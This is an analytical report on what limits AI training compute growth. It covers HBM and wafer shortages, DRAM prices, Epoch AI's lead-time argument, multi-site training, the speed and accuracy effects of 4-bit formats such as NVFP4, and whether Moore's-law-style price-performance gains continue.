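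Memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Each new chip needs much more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The shortage led large customers to reportedly offer to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them. More spending can ease the shortage, but only after the new lines start producing.

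Leading-edge wafers are likely to become scarcer next, because Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process and AI chips will take a larger share of advanced production. AI chips would need about 1.8 times as many wafers each year if the total computing power of the chips sold keeps growing 2.5 times a year and the computing power per wafer grows 1.4 times a year. As a rough estimate, their needs would rise from 12 percent of 2025's capacity to half of it by early 2028 and all of it by early 2029.

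TSMC is expanding, so the actual limit should come later. The company expects to more than double capacity for its 2-nanometer family of processes in 2027, and another 3-nanometer factory should start volume production in the first half of 2028. But Wei has said the gap between demand and TSMC's advanced capacity is far larger than outsiders imagine, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026).

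### Memory prices

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Manufacturers have prioritized HBM, which leaves less capacity for other DRAM and raises memory prices for all buyers.

DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent in a year, while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

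DRAM prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce estimated that contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, and forecast a 20 percent rise for the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). It later lowered its fourth-quarter forecast to 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM, or 15 to 20 percent for all DRAM including HBM. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half of purchases, and PC and phone makers can barely afford to pay more, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

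The DRAM shortage may continue even though prices are rising more slowly. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expected shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right only if the cuts fall on some buyers, perhaps those without long-term contracts, while total output still rises.

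In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and that their total capital spending would rise by 50 percent in 2027. If so, spending on everything else would fall by about 10 percent that year.

For a training system, that share looks too high. Memory makes up only about a quarter of a Rubin rack's price, according to an outside estimate reported by PC Gamer. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers and storage, which may need more memory relative to their price. Based on Foxconn's figure for racks per gigawatt, the memory for a one-gigawatt Rubin site would cost about $7 billion. If memory prices doubled again, the whole site would cost about 15 percent more. That is expensive, but it would not stop a developer that could already afford the site.

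The supply of memory is therefore a tighter limit than its price. Chip designers can partly get around this limit. Nvidia is reportedly considering a version of its planned Rubin Ultra with stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 percent more GPUs. Memory would cost 10 to 20 percent more per unit in 2027, because the cost of each stack's base would be spread over fewer layers.

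TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would then rise by 8 to 31 percent over the year. They fall in 2028 in TrendForce's main scenario and from the last quarter of 2027 in a more pessimistic one.

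Memory prices are expected to fall because of both new factories and weaker demand. TrendForce expects demand to weaken partly because power is limited and Nvidia may lend less to the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips. Cheaper memory in 2028 could therefore be a sign that another limit has begun to slow construction.

### Epoch AI's argument about lead times

Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI argued that it gets longer as projects get larger, because each increase in scale adds a slower step:

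| Investment in computing | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

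Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Since cautious investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, longer lead times delay each later step. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

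A delay of five years may seem too long, since growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. But the delays accumulate. Suppose OpenAI's computing grows 2.2-fold in each round of investment, and a round takes one year at first. Each round is about a third of a tenfold increase (0.34, in logarithms), so it makes all later rounds about a third of a year longer. If each tenfold increase adds *d* years to the lead time, then over *n* rounds

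**total delay ≈ 0.34 × *d* × *n*² / 2**

Reaching $1 trillion takes 5.3 rounds. If *d* is one year, the total delay is about 4.9 years, which reproduces Epoch AI's date.

The result depends heavily on *d*, and Epoch AI uses inconsistent values for it. Most of the article uses a year for each tenfold increase, but in the closing caveat Epoch AI says that lead times might increase by "4 months instead of 8 months". An eight-month increase gives a delay of about 3.2 years and puts the trillion-dollar cluster in 2033 or 2034, while a four-month increase gives a delay of 1.6 years and a date of about 2032. Much of the difference between eight months and a year comes from the new chip factory in the last row of the table. Without that row, lead times rise from almost nothing at $30 million to two years at $30 billion, or eight months per tenfold increase.

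### Do the data centers of 2026 support it?

Epoch AI's later data agree with its estimate in the table of two to three years for very large data centers. Its dashboard gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site, and Epoch AI reports a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site reaches one gigawatt, so these figures exclude the time needed for planning and permits beforehand and for training a model afterward.

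xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. That phase had about 100,000 H100s. xAI projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months to reach one gigawatt, about seven times the power of the first phase. That is eight more months of construction, or about nine more months per tenfold increase in power. So even the fastest builder needs longer for a larger site, though two projects, one of them measured by the company's own projection, are thin evidence.

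The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI dates the first data center with the capacity of 100,000 H100s to September 2024. Colossus 2 had the capacity of 1.5 million by November 2026, a 15-fold increase in 26 months. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, so its spending is growing faster than when Epoch AI calculated the growth rate of 2.2. Meta's Hyperion site is also expected sooner than late 2029 or 2030, the forecast in the lead-time article. The dashboard now projects that it will have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

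Builders also seem to have roughly kept to schedule on the first gigawatt sites, five of which were due in 2026, according to Quartz. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Its IT power in November implies a total of about one gigawatt, so it was at most a few months late.

Lead times have slowed growth only a little because companies have started new projects before finishing earlier ones. A company that starts a new site every year also opens one every year, whether each takes one year or three to build. Long lead times reduce growth only if they keep getting longer or if investors hold back money until they see results. In 2026 investors mostly did not hold back, as Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion show. If investors became more cautious, the delays in Epoch AI's argument would slow growth much more.

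However, the sites now under construction point to slower growth. Record capacity would grow 2.2 times a year between Colossus 2 in November 2026 and Hyperion in January 2028, compared with 3.3 times a year until now. Given typical build times, only a project built as fast as Colossus 2, or one that Epoch AI has missed, could still raise the January 2028 record much further.

### Using several sites, or a larger share of the chips

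A developer can avoid the limits on any one site by training a model across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites combine their changes to the parameters.

Fast connections make it practical to split training between sites. For example, two sites that together perform 4e19 FLOP/s could train a one-trillion-parameter model in steps of 60 million tokens. Each step takes 6 × 1e12 × 6e7, or 3.6e20, operations, which is 9 seconds of work. At two bytes per parameter, each site has 2 terabytes of changes to send, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits per second. Some of the transfer can happen while the chips are still calculating, so the sites lose less than a fifth of their time. That fraction grows if the chips get faster and the link does not.

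Several smaller sites are easier to supply with power than one large site. Three one-gigawatt sites can use different parts of the grid, and builders can work on all of them at once. The developer still needs the same number of chips and at least as much electricity and money in total, so splitting the work across sites eases limits on local power and construction time but not on memory or wafers.

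If chips are scarce, developers can use a larger share of the ones they have for training. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another one to two years this way, even if their total computing grew more slowly. If total computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the share used for the largest run has to double each year to sustain that pace. A developer that starts at 10 percent, roughly the share of OpenAI's research computing that went into final training runs in 2024, would reach 40 percent after two years and 80 percent after three. That would leave little for the experiments that make the next run worthwhile. A developer could also use chips that now serve customers, but it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for its next system.

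### Which limit is nearest?

For the AI industry as a whole, memory is currently the main constraint. It limits how many chips Nvidia and its competitors can make, and Epoch AI expects that to continue through 2027. Wafer supply could become the main constraint around 2028, depending on how quickly TSMC's new factories reach full production.

These shortages affect the largest training system less, because a rich developer can sign long-term contracts and outbid smaller buyers. The first limit on its growth is the time it takes to build a very large site and connect it to power. On current construction plans, this will slow growth at the largest site to about 2.2 times a year by the start of 2028. It would then take about 1.6 times as long to multiply computing capacity by any given amount as at Nesov's pace of 3.55 times a year. Nesov calculates a much larger slowdown, 3.7 times, for the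 period after spending levels off. A developer that links several sites could avoid part of the construction slowdown if it can get the chips.

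## How much do lower-precision number formats add?

Developers can also get more computing out of each chip by storing numbers with fewer bits. On Nvidia's GB200, peak speed doubles with each step from 16 bits to 8 to 4, but overall training speeds up much less. In Nvidia's tests, moving from an 8-bit to a 4-bit format made training 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. A developer can get that gain only once.

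### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two and so determine the range of sizes the format can cover. The fraction bits, also called the mantissa, pick a point between that power of two and the next, and so determine the precision. Except for numbers very close to zero,

**value = ± 2^exponent × (1 + fraction)**

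The number 3.3 is 2¹ × 1.65, so the chip has to store an exponent of 1 and a fraction of 0.65. Seven fraction bits can represent 128 different fractions, one of which is very close to 0.65, but one bit can represent only 0 and 0.5.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | 3.3 in bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | Value stored | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0 10000000 1010011 | 3.297 | about 3.4e38 |
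| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0 1000 101 | 3.25 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0 10000 11 | 3.5 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0 10 1 | 3 | 6 |

The labels in brackets give the number of exponent and mantissa bits. Chips add a fixed amount to the exponent before storing it, so negative exponents don't need a second sign bit.

Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips.

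### NVFP4 and its scale factors

The four bits of an NVFP4 number allow 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or a minus sign. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how a model's numbers are converted to these values. Each block of 16 neighboring numbers shares one FP8 scale factor, equal to the largest magnitude in the block divided by 6. The chip divides each number by this factor and rounds the result to the nearest listed value. It multiplies the factor back in during the calculation.

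The largest possible FP8 factor is 448, so the largest number a block can represent is 6 × 448, or 2,688. NVFP4 therefore adds one 32-bit (FP32) factor for the whole tensor, the matrix or larger array that the block belongs to. This factor rescales the tensor so that its largest number becomes 2,688. The block factors add half a bit per number, bringing NVFP4's total to about 4.5 bits per number.

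A single unusually large number can spoil a block. Suppose the largest number in a block is 1.5, which gives a scale factor of 0.25. If another number in the block were 24, the factor would have to be 4:

| Original number | Stored with a factor of 0.25 | Stored with a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The outlier wipes out three of these four numbers and raises the other by a third.

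MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format, uses the same 16 patterns but shares each factor among 32 numbers, so an outlier can make 31 others less accurate, compared with 15 in NVFP4. Its factors must also be powers of two. If the largest number in a block is 1.7, the ideal factor is 0.283. NVFP4 can store 0.281, which turns 1.7 into 1.69. MXFP4 normally rounds the factor up, here to 0.5, which turns 1.7 into 1.5 and leaves the patterns for 4 and 6 unused.

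*FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) tested these design choices on a 350-million-parameter model. NVFP4's scale factor was one of the two best, and shrinking blocks below 16 helped little. Nvidia compared the two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The model's final loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more training text to match the NVFP4 model.

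### From 16 bits to 8

Most of the arithmetic in training happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of parameters by the data passing through the model. Each layer needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which compute the gradients used to update the parameters. A developer has to use a faster format in all three multiplications to get its full benefit.

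Chmiel and colleagues summarize how 8-bit training developed. An early test used 100 billion tokens. A later one trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, but it became unstable late in the run and needed a change to the model's design. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in FP8. DeepSeek avoided the instability by giving smaller groups of numbers their own scale factors.

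Nvidia's FP8 method, which follows DeepSeek's, uses one scaling factor for each block of 128 by 128 parameters. FP8 can represent a much wider range of values than FP4, so each factor can cover a far larger block. By 2025 FP8 was common enough that Nvidia used it instead of BF16 as the baseline for its main 4-bit experiment.

### From 8 bits to 4

Nesov's case for 4-bit training in 2025 rested on a paper from that May, *FP4 All the Way*. Chmiel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, with 4-bit inputs to all three matrix multiplications. They used 256 of Intel's Gaudi2 chips, which have no 4-bit circuits, so they simulated the format and could not measure any speedup.

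The 4-bit model averaged 57.4 percent on six tests, compared with 57.9 percent for a BF16 model. Chmiel and colleagues then trained the 4-bit model on another 20 billion tokens with the backward multiplications in BF16. Its average rose to 58.8 percent, slightly above the 58.0 percent of a BF16 model trained on the same amount of text. The forward pass stayed in FP4 during this last phase, although Nesov described the phase as training in BF16.

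The paper also explains why precision matters more near the end of training. Let *g* be the typical size of the gradient for one parameter and *σ* the typical rounding noise. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, a training step with the best step size makes this share of the progress that exact gradients would allow:

**g² / (g² + σ²)**

As gradients shrink during training, the noise matters more. Progress is most sensitive to noise when *g* is √3 times *σ*, and Chmiel and colleagues recommend switching to higher precision below that threshold. They call further progress there negligible, but by their formula a step at the threshold still makes three-quarters of the normal progress, so low precision becomes a problem gradually.

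In its much longer main experiment, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and a second copy in FP8. Each run took about 7e23 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). Nvidia needed four techniques to make the 4-bit run work.

It left 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the model. When every linear layer was in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

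Nvidia used random Hadamard transforms to spread outliers over their neighbors. For example, a transform can turn a block of one 16 and fifteen zeros into sixteen numbers that are each 4 or -4, which the 4-bit format can store exactly. The software transforms both inputs to a multiplication, so the effect cancels out. Nvidia used the transforms only when computing the gradients of the parameters.

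Each square of 16 by 16 parameters shared a single scale factor. The chip reads a parameter matrix along its rows in the forward pass and along its columns in the backward pass. With ordinary blocks, it would round the same parameter differently in each pass, so the gradients would be computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

It also used stochastic rounding on the gradients. This method rounds 2.25 up to 3 a quarter of the time and down to 2 otherwise, so the average stays correct. Ordinary rounding turns every 2.25 into 2, and such errors add up over many steps.

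The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and was slightly more than 1.5 percent above it at the end. Most test scores were similar. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model averaged higher on mathematics and multilingual tests but lower on programming tests, at 56.7 percent compared with 59.5 percent. Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests caused the programming gap.

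Switching to BF16 late in training can close much of the gap in loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details efficiency of the NVFP4 format for LLM training*, switching after 8.2 trillion tokens reduced the gap considerably, but switching near the end of the run had little effect. Switching only the forward pass worked almost as well as switching everything. Chmiel and colleagues closed their gap by switching only the backward pass, so researchers do not yet agree on where in the computation low precision causes the gap.

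### The largest 4-bit run so far

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Nvidia pretrained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens and says this is the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training it knows of. The run took about 6.6e24 FLOP, counting only the active parameters. That is nine times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter run, but only about a third of GPT-4's training compute and a two-hundredth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026.

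Nvidia took the 4-bit model as it stood after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched it to BF16, and trained each branch on another 74 billion tokens. The loss of the 4-bit run was on average less than 0.4 percent above that of the BF16 branches. This is an indirect measure, because Nvidia did not train a second copy in higher precision, and each branch started from a model that had already trained for trillions of tokens in 4 bits. The gap on the third branch shrank to 0.03 percent, but only because both versions were diverging by then.

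The run diverged twice, first after about 8 trillion tokens. Nvidia traced that divergence to the gradients for the output layer, which it had added up in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Even BF16 was too coarse for this step, and small contributions were lost to rounding. Nvidia went back to an earlier version of the model and restored FP32.

Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, which occurred after about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, although earlier 4-bit training could have left the model fragile. Nvidia returned to the version saved at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and ended the run early, at 20 trillion. On a frontier run, losing weeks of work could outweigh the format's savings.

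In smaller tests, results depend heavily on how the 4-bit format is used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several 4-bit methods for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. With Nvidia's software and the last four blocks of layers kept in BF16, the final loss was 0.87 percent higher than with BF16 training, and without those BF16 blocks it was 1.34 percent higher. Other NVFP4 methods ended 2.2 to 2.9 percent higher, worse than an MXFP4 method at 2.1 percent. These figures come from the last logged batch of each run, so small differences mean little.

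Academic work on 4-bit training is on a smaller scale still. *TetraJet-v2* (2025), which tries to control outliers and parameters that flip back and forth between two rounded values, trained models of up to 370 million parameters on up to 212 billion tokens. Most of the large-scale evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

### What lower precision costs in accuracy

Scaling laws for precision try to predict how much worse a model becomes when it trains with fewer bits. A common scaling law without precision is

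**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, propose that low precision acts like a smaller *N*, as if the model had fewer parameters than it does. A developer can then make up for the loss with a larger model, which it can afford because the chips run faster. Their law suggests that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

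*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that at low precision, adding training text eventually makes the model worse. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all delay that point. NVFP4 has small blocks, and Nvidia's runs do not seem to have reached that point. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. The example one-trillion-parameter model, trained on 60 trillion tokens, has only 60 tokens per parameter.

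These laws are not yet reliable enough to predict the result of a frontier training run at 4-bit precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* found that Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted low-precision floating-point experiments poorly. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still mostly empirical.

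In Nvidia's comparison of NVFP4 and MXFP4, making up a difference of one percentage point in loss took 36 percent more training text. At roughly that rate, Nemotron 3 Ultra would need about 13 percent more text to close its 0.4 percent gap, and the 12-billion-parameter model would need nearly 60 percent more to close its 1.5 percent gap. Training on 60 percent more text would cancel most or all of a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times. But test scores worsened less than the loss did, and a well-timed switch to BF16 removes part of the gap. The rate also comes from a single small model, and it could be higher for a frontier model, which gains less from each extra token.

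### Peak speed and actual speed

On the GB200, FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16, and NVFP4 has four times. On the newer GB300, NVFP4 has six times the peak speed of BF16, while FP8 still has two. Nvidia measured how fast training ran in FP8 and NVFP4 on both chips, using two of Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Speeds in the table are in trillions of FLOP/s per GPU, and utilization is relative to the peak for each format:

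| Model and chip | FP8 speed | NVFP4 speed | Speed-up | FP8 utilization | NVFP4 utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, GB200 | 1,497 | 2,017 | 1.35× | 30% | 20% |
| 8 billion, GB300 | 1,759 | 2,301 | 1.31× | 35% | 15% |
| 405 billion, GB200 | 1,557 | 2,241 | 1.44× | 31% | 22% |
| 405 billion, GB300 | 2,103 | 3,633 | 1.73× | 42% | 24% |

Chmiel and colleagues had predicted a gain of 35 to 40 percent over FP8, close to three of the four results.

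The gain is smaller than the increase in peak speed because only part of the work gets faster. Nvidia used NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, in higher precision. Exchanging data between chips also takes time. If a share *p* of the original training time runs *k* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

**speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)**

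For the larger model, the measured speed-ups imply that *p* is 61 percent on the GB200, where *k* is 2, and 63 percent on the GB300, where *k* is 3. With *p* at 62 percent, even infinitely fast 4-bit arithmetic would make training only about 2.6 times as fast. To gain more, developers would have to use 4 bits in more of the model or speed up the rest of training.

Gains over BF16 are also modest. *NVIDIA NVFP4 Training Delivers 1.59x Speed Boost Without Accuracy Loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,850 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in NVFP4 and 1,165 trillion in BF16. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports a speedup of up to about 1.6 times. The FP8 result on the GB200 in the table is about 1.3 times the same BF16 speed, although Nvidia used different software for the two tests.

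Nvidia says NVFP4 had no measurable effect on accuracy in tests against FP8. However, the loss was on average 0.026 higher with NVFP4, or about 0.7 percent of the final loss, which is similar to the gaps in the longer experiments.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, is a fairer test in one respect. It times training to a set level of quality, so the result includes any extra training that a coarser format needs. According to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, 512 GB300s trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to the required level in 64.6 minutes with NVFP4, 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s in FP8. But the chip changed as well as the format. In the table, the newer chip alone is 1.35 times as fast in FP8 on this model, which would leave a gain of about 1.4 times for the format. A run of about an hour is also weak evidence that training would stay stable for months.

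Reinforcement learning may benefit more than pretraining because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts at problems, and generating text works well in 4 bits. Nvidia quotes a researcher at Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, reporting "significant latency and throughput gains" from NVFP4 in large-scale reinforcement learning, but gives no figure.

### Rubin's speeds

Nvidia's Rubin widens the speed gap between number formats. Nesov reads its specifications to mean that FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, compared with twice as fast on Blackwell. In 2025 he put Rubin's FP8 speed at 17e15 FLOP/s per GPU, which implies about 3.9e15 FLOP/s in BF16. Nvidia lists 35e15 FLOP/s for training in NVFP4.

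| Peak FLOP/s per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin compared with GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5e15 | 2.5e15 | about 3.9e15 | 1.5× |
| FP8 | 5e15 | 5e15 | about 17e15 | 3.4× |
| NVFP4 | 10e15 | 15e15 | 35e15 | 3.5× |

A Rubin GPU would be only about 1.5 times as fast as a GB200 for a developer that still trained in BF16. A developer that trains in FP8 gets more than three times the peak speed without changing its methods. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 would double peak speed again.

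The new ratios suggest that Nvidia has given more of the chip to low-precision circuits. Nesov suspected the same of the GB300, whose 4-bit speed rose by half while its other speeds in the table did not change. He also noted that Rubin moves some networking circuits to separate chips, which frees space for computing and could raise speeds in every format.

In 2025 Nesov estimated that price-performance for pretraining could reach about four times its trend level by 2027 or 2028. He compared a GB200 rack running in FP8 with a planned Rubin rack running in FP4. The planned rack had 72 ordinary Rubin GPUs and 144 Rubin CPX chips, which lack expensive high-bandwidth memory. He put its speed at 4e18 FLOP/s, 11 times the GB200 rack's 0.36e18. He assumed that the new rack would cost 1.5 times as much and that normal progress would have doubled speed per dollar. That leaves a gain over the trend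 of 11 / (1.5 × 2), or 3.7 times.

The format change contributes a factor of two to that result. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from hardware, mostly the CPX chips. One commenter asked whether these chips would be useful in pretraining, given that their connections to other chips are more than ten times slower than those of ordinary GPUs. Nesov calculated that they would spend enough time computing between transfers if the model's matrices had at least 17,000 rows and columns, so they would suit only very large models.

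Nvidia has started shipping Rubin chips. Nesov's later estimates count only ordinary Rubin racks, without CPX. Such a rack has a peak speed of 2.5e18 FLOP/s in NVFP4, seven times that of a GB200 rack in FP8. Nesov had expected a lower speed, guessing 25e15 FLOP/s for the ordinary GPU. He now estimates that the data center cost per chip rises by about 90 percent from GB200 to Rubin. Dividing 7 by 1.9, and then by 2 for normal progress, gives a gain of about 1.8 times above trend, less than half his original estimate. The whole gain comes from the change of format, and it would be smaller at the speed-ups Nvidia measured for training.

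### One system, three totals

A single training system can produce very different totals in FLOP. Take 800,000 Blackwell dies, which make up 400,000 GPUs, about the size of the Abilene site. In three months, or 7.9 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, the system performs about 3e27 FLOP in BF16, 6e27 in FP8 or 1.3e28 in NVFP4. The last column of this table uses Nvidia's measured speeds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead:

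| Format | Peak FLOP/s of the system | FLOP at 40% utilization | FLOP at measured speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1e21 | 3.2e27 | 3.7e27 |
| FP8 | 2e21 | 6.3e27 | 4.7e27 |
| NVFP4 | 4e21 | 1.3e28 | 6.4e27 |

NVFP4's advantage over BF16 shrinks from fourfold to about 1.7-fold. Nvidia ran the FP8 and NVFP4 tests on only four GPUs, and a system 100,000 times larger would lose more time to communication. Assuming 40 percent utilization in every format therefore overstates the compute of 4-bit runs.

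These totals also count operations that are not equivalent. A BF16 multiplication keeps more of the information in its inputs than a 4-bit one, so 1e27 operations in BF16 should produce a better model than 1e27 in NVFP4. The experiments suggest this difference is fairly small when the method works well. By the rough estimate above, a 4-bit run needs 13 to 60 percent more operations to reach the same loss. A run "in NVFP4" also does part of its work in BF16, so a single label is only approximate.

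Comparing totals in different formats can distort growth rates much more. Suppose a developer replaces each of its GB200s with one Rubin GPU two years later. Its total peak speed grows 1.5-fold if it measures both systems in BF16 and 3.5-fold if it measures both in NVFP4. If it measures the old system in BF16 and the new one in NVFP4, the increase is 14-fold, or 3.7-fold a year. That matches the growth rate of Nesov's BF16 series over the whole boom, even though the developer has the same number of GPUs as before.

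A series that stays in BF16 avoids this problem, but it understates progress once developers have moved to other formats, particularly with Rubin. To make growth rates comparable, a series should state its format, use measured speeds where they exist, and show gains from changing formats separately.

### Why the gains run out

Halving the format again, from 4 bits to 2, would leave only a sign and one other bit, so each number could only be −1, 0 or 1 before scaling. An 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers would add a quarter to the storage, compared with an eighth in NVFP4. Researchers may find ways to train with such numbers, but 4-bit training already needs higher precision in its most sensitive layers.

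Replacing high-precision circuits with low-precision ones can also add only so much speed. Nvidia can devote less of each new chip to BF16 and more to 4-bit arithmetic until few BF16 circuits are left to replace. After that, 4-bit speed can grow only as fast as the chip as a whole improves.

The remaining gain depends on which number formats frontier developers already use for training. Nesov's estimates assume that they have trained in FP8 since 2024, which would leave one step, from FP8 to NVFP4. In 2025, Nvidia's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* described 4-bit training as still in the research phase and named OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft AI among the organizations Nvidia was working with. Some developers may already have taken this step, because their private methods may be ahead of the published ones.

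For a developer still using FP8, a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times equals 10 to 20 months of price-performance growth at 1.4 times a year, before accounting for any loss of accuracy. That is a small part of the roughly 22 years that a 2,000-fold increase takes in Nesov's example.

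## Is computing still getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law?

Computing is still getting cheaper at nearly the pace of Moore's law. In a fixed number format, the computing speed that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 a year, compared with 1.41 for a doubling every two years. But the cost of a single transistor may not have fallen since 2011. If so, the gains depend on better chip design, larger packages and Nvidia's pricing as well as on smaller transistors.

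### Four trends called Moore's law

Gordon Moore's 1965 observation was about both quantity and price. As the magazine Asterisk words it, the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor doubles about every two years. People now use "Moore's law" for at least four trends, which no longer move together.

Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly than Moore's law implies. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that AI researchers used from 2010 on. The number of transistors per chip grew 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. The chips got only slightly larger, so most of the increase came from density. They cannot get much larger, because the machines that print the circuits can expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time.

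The cost per transistor has stopped falling, according to figures from International Business Strategies cited by Asterisk. It reached its lowest point in 2011 with the 28-nanometer generation, and by the 3-nanometer generation it had risen back to roughly its 2005 level.

The speed of a whole chip has grown by 36 percent a year in 16-bit formats, according to Epoch AI. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, so chips have become faster mainly by doing more operations at once. An introduction to Epoch AI's hardware database gives about 20 percent a year for raw operations, excluding gains from lower precision and from tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. The rate also depends on what counts as a chip. A GB200 GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but it contains two dies, so each die is only 1.25 times as fast.

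Nesov's forecast depends on the trend in speed per dollar. This can keep rising after transistors stop getting cheaper, because a buyer also pays for memory, packaging, profit, networks and buildings, and a faster chip spreads those costs over more operations.

### Measurements from 2017 to 2023

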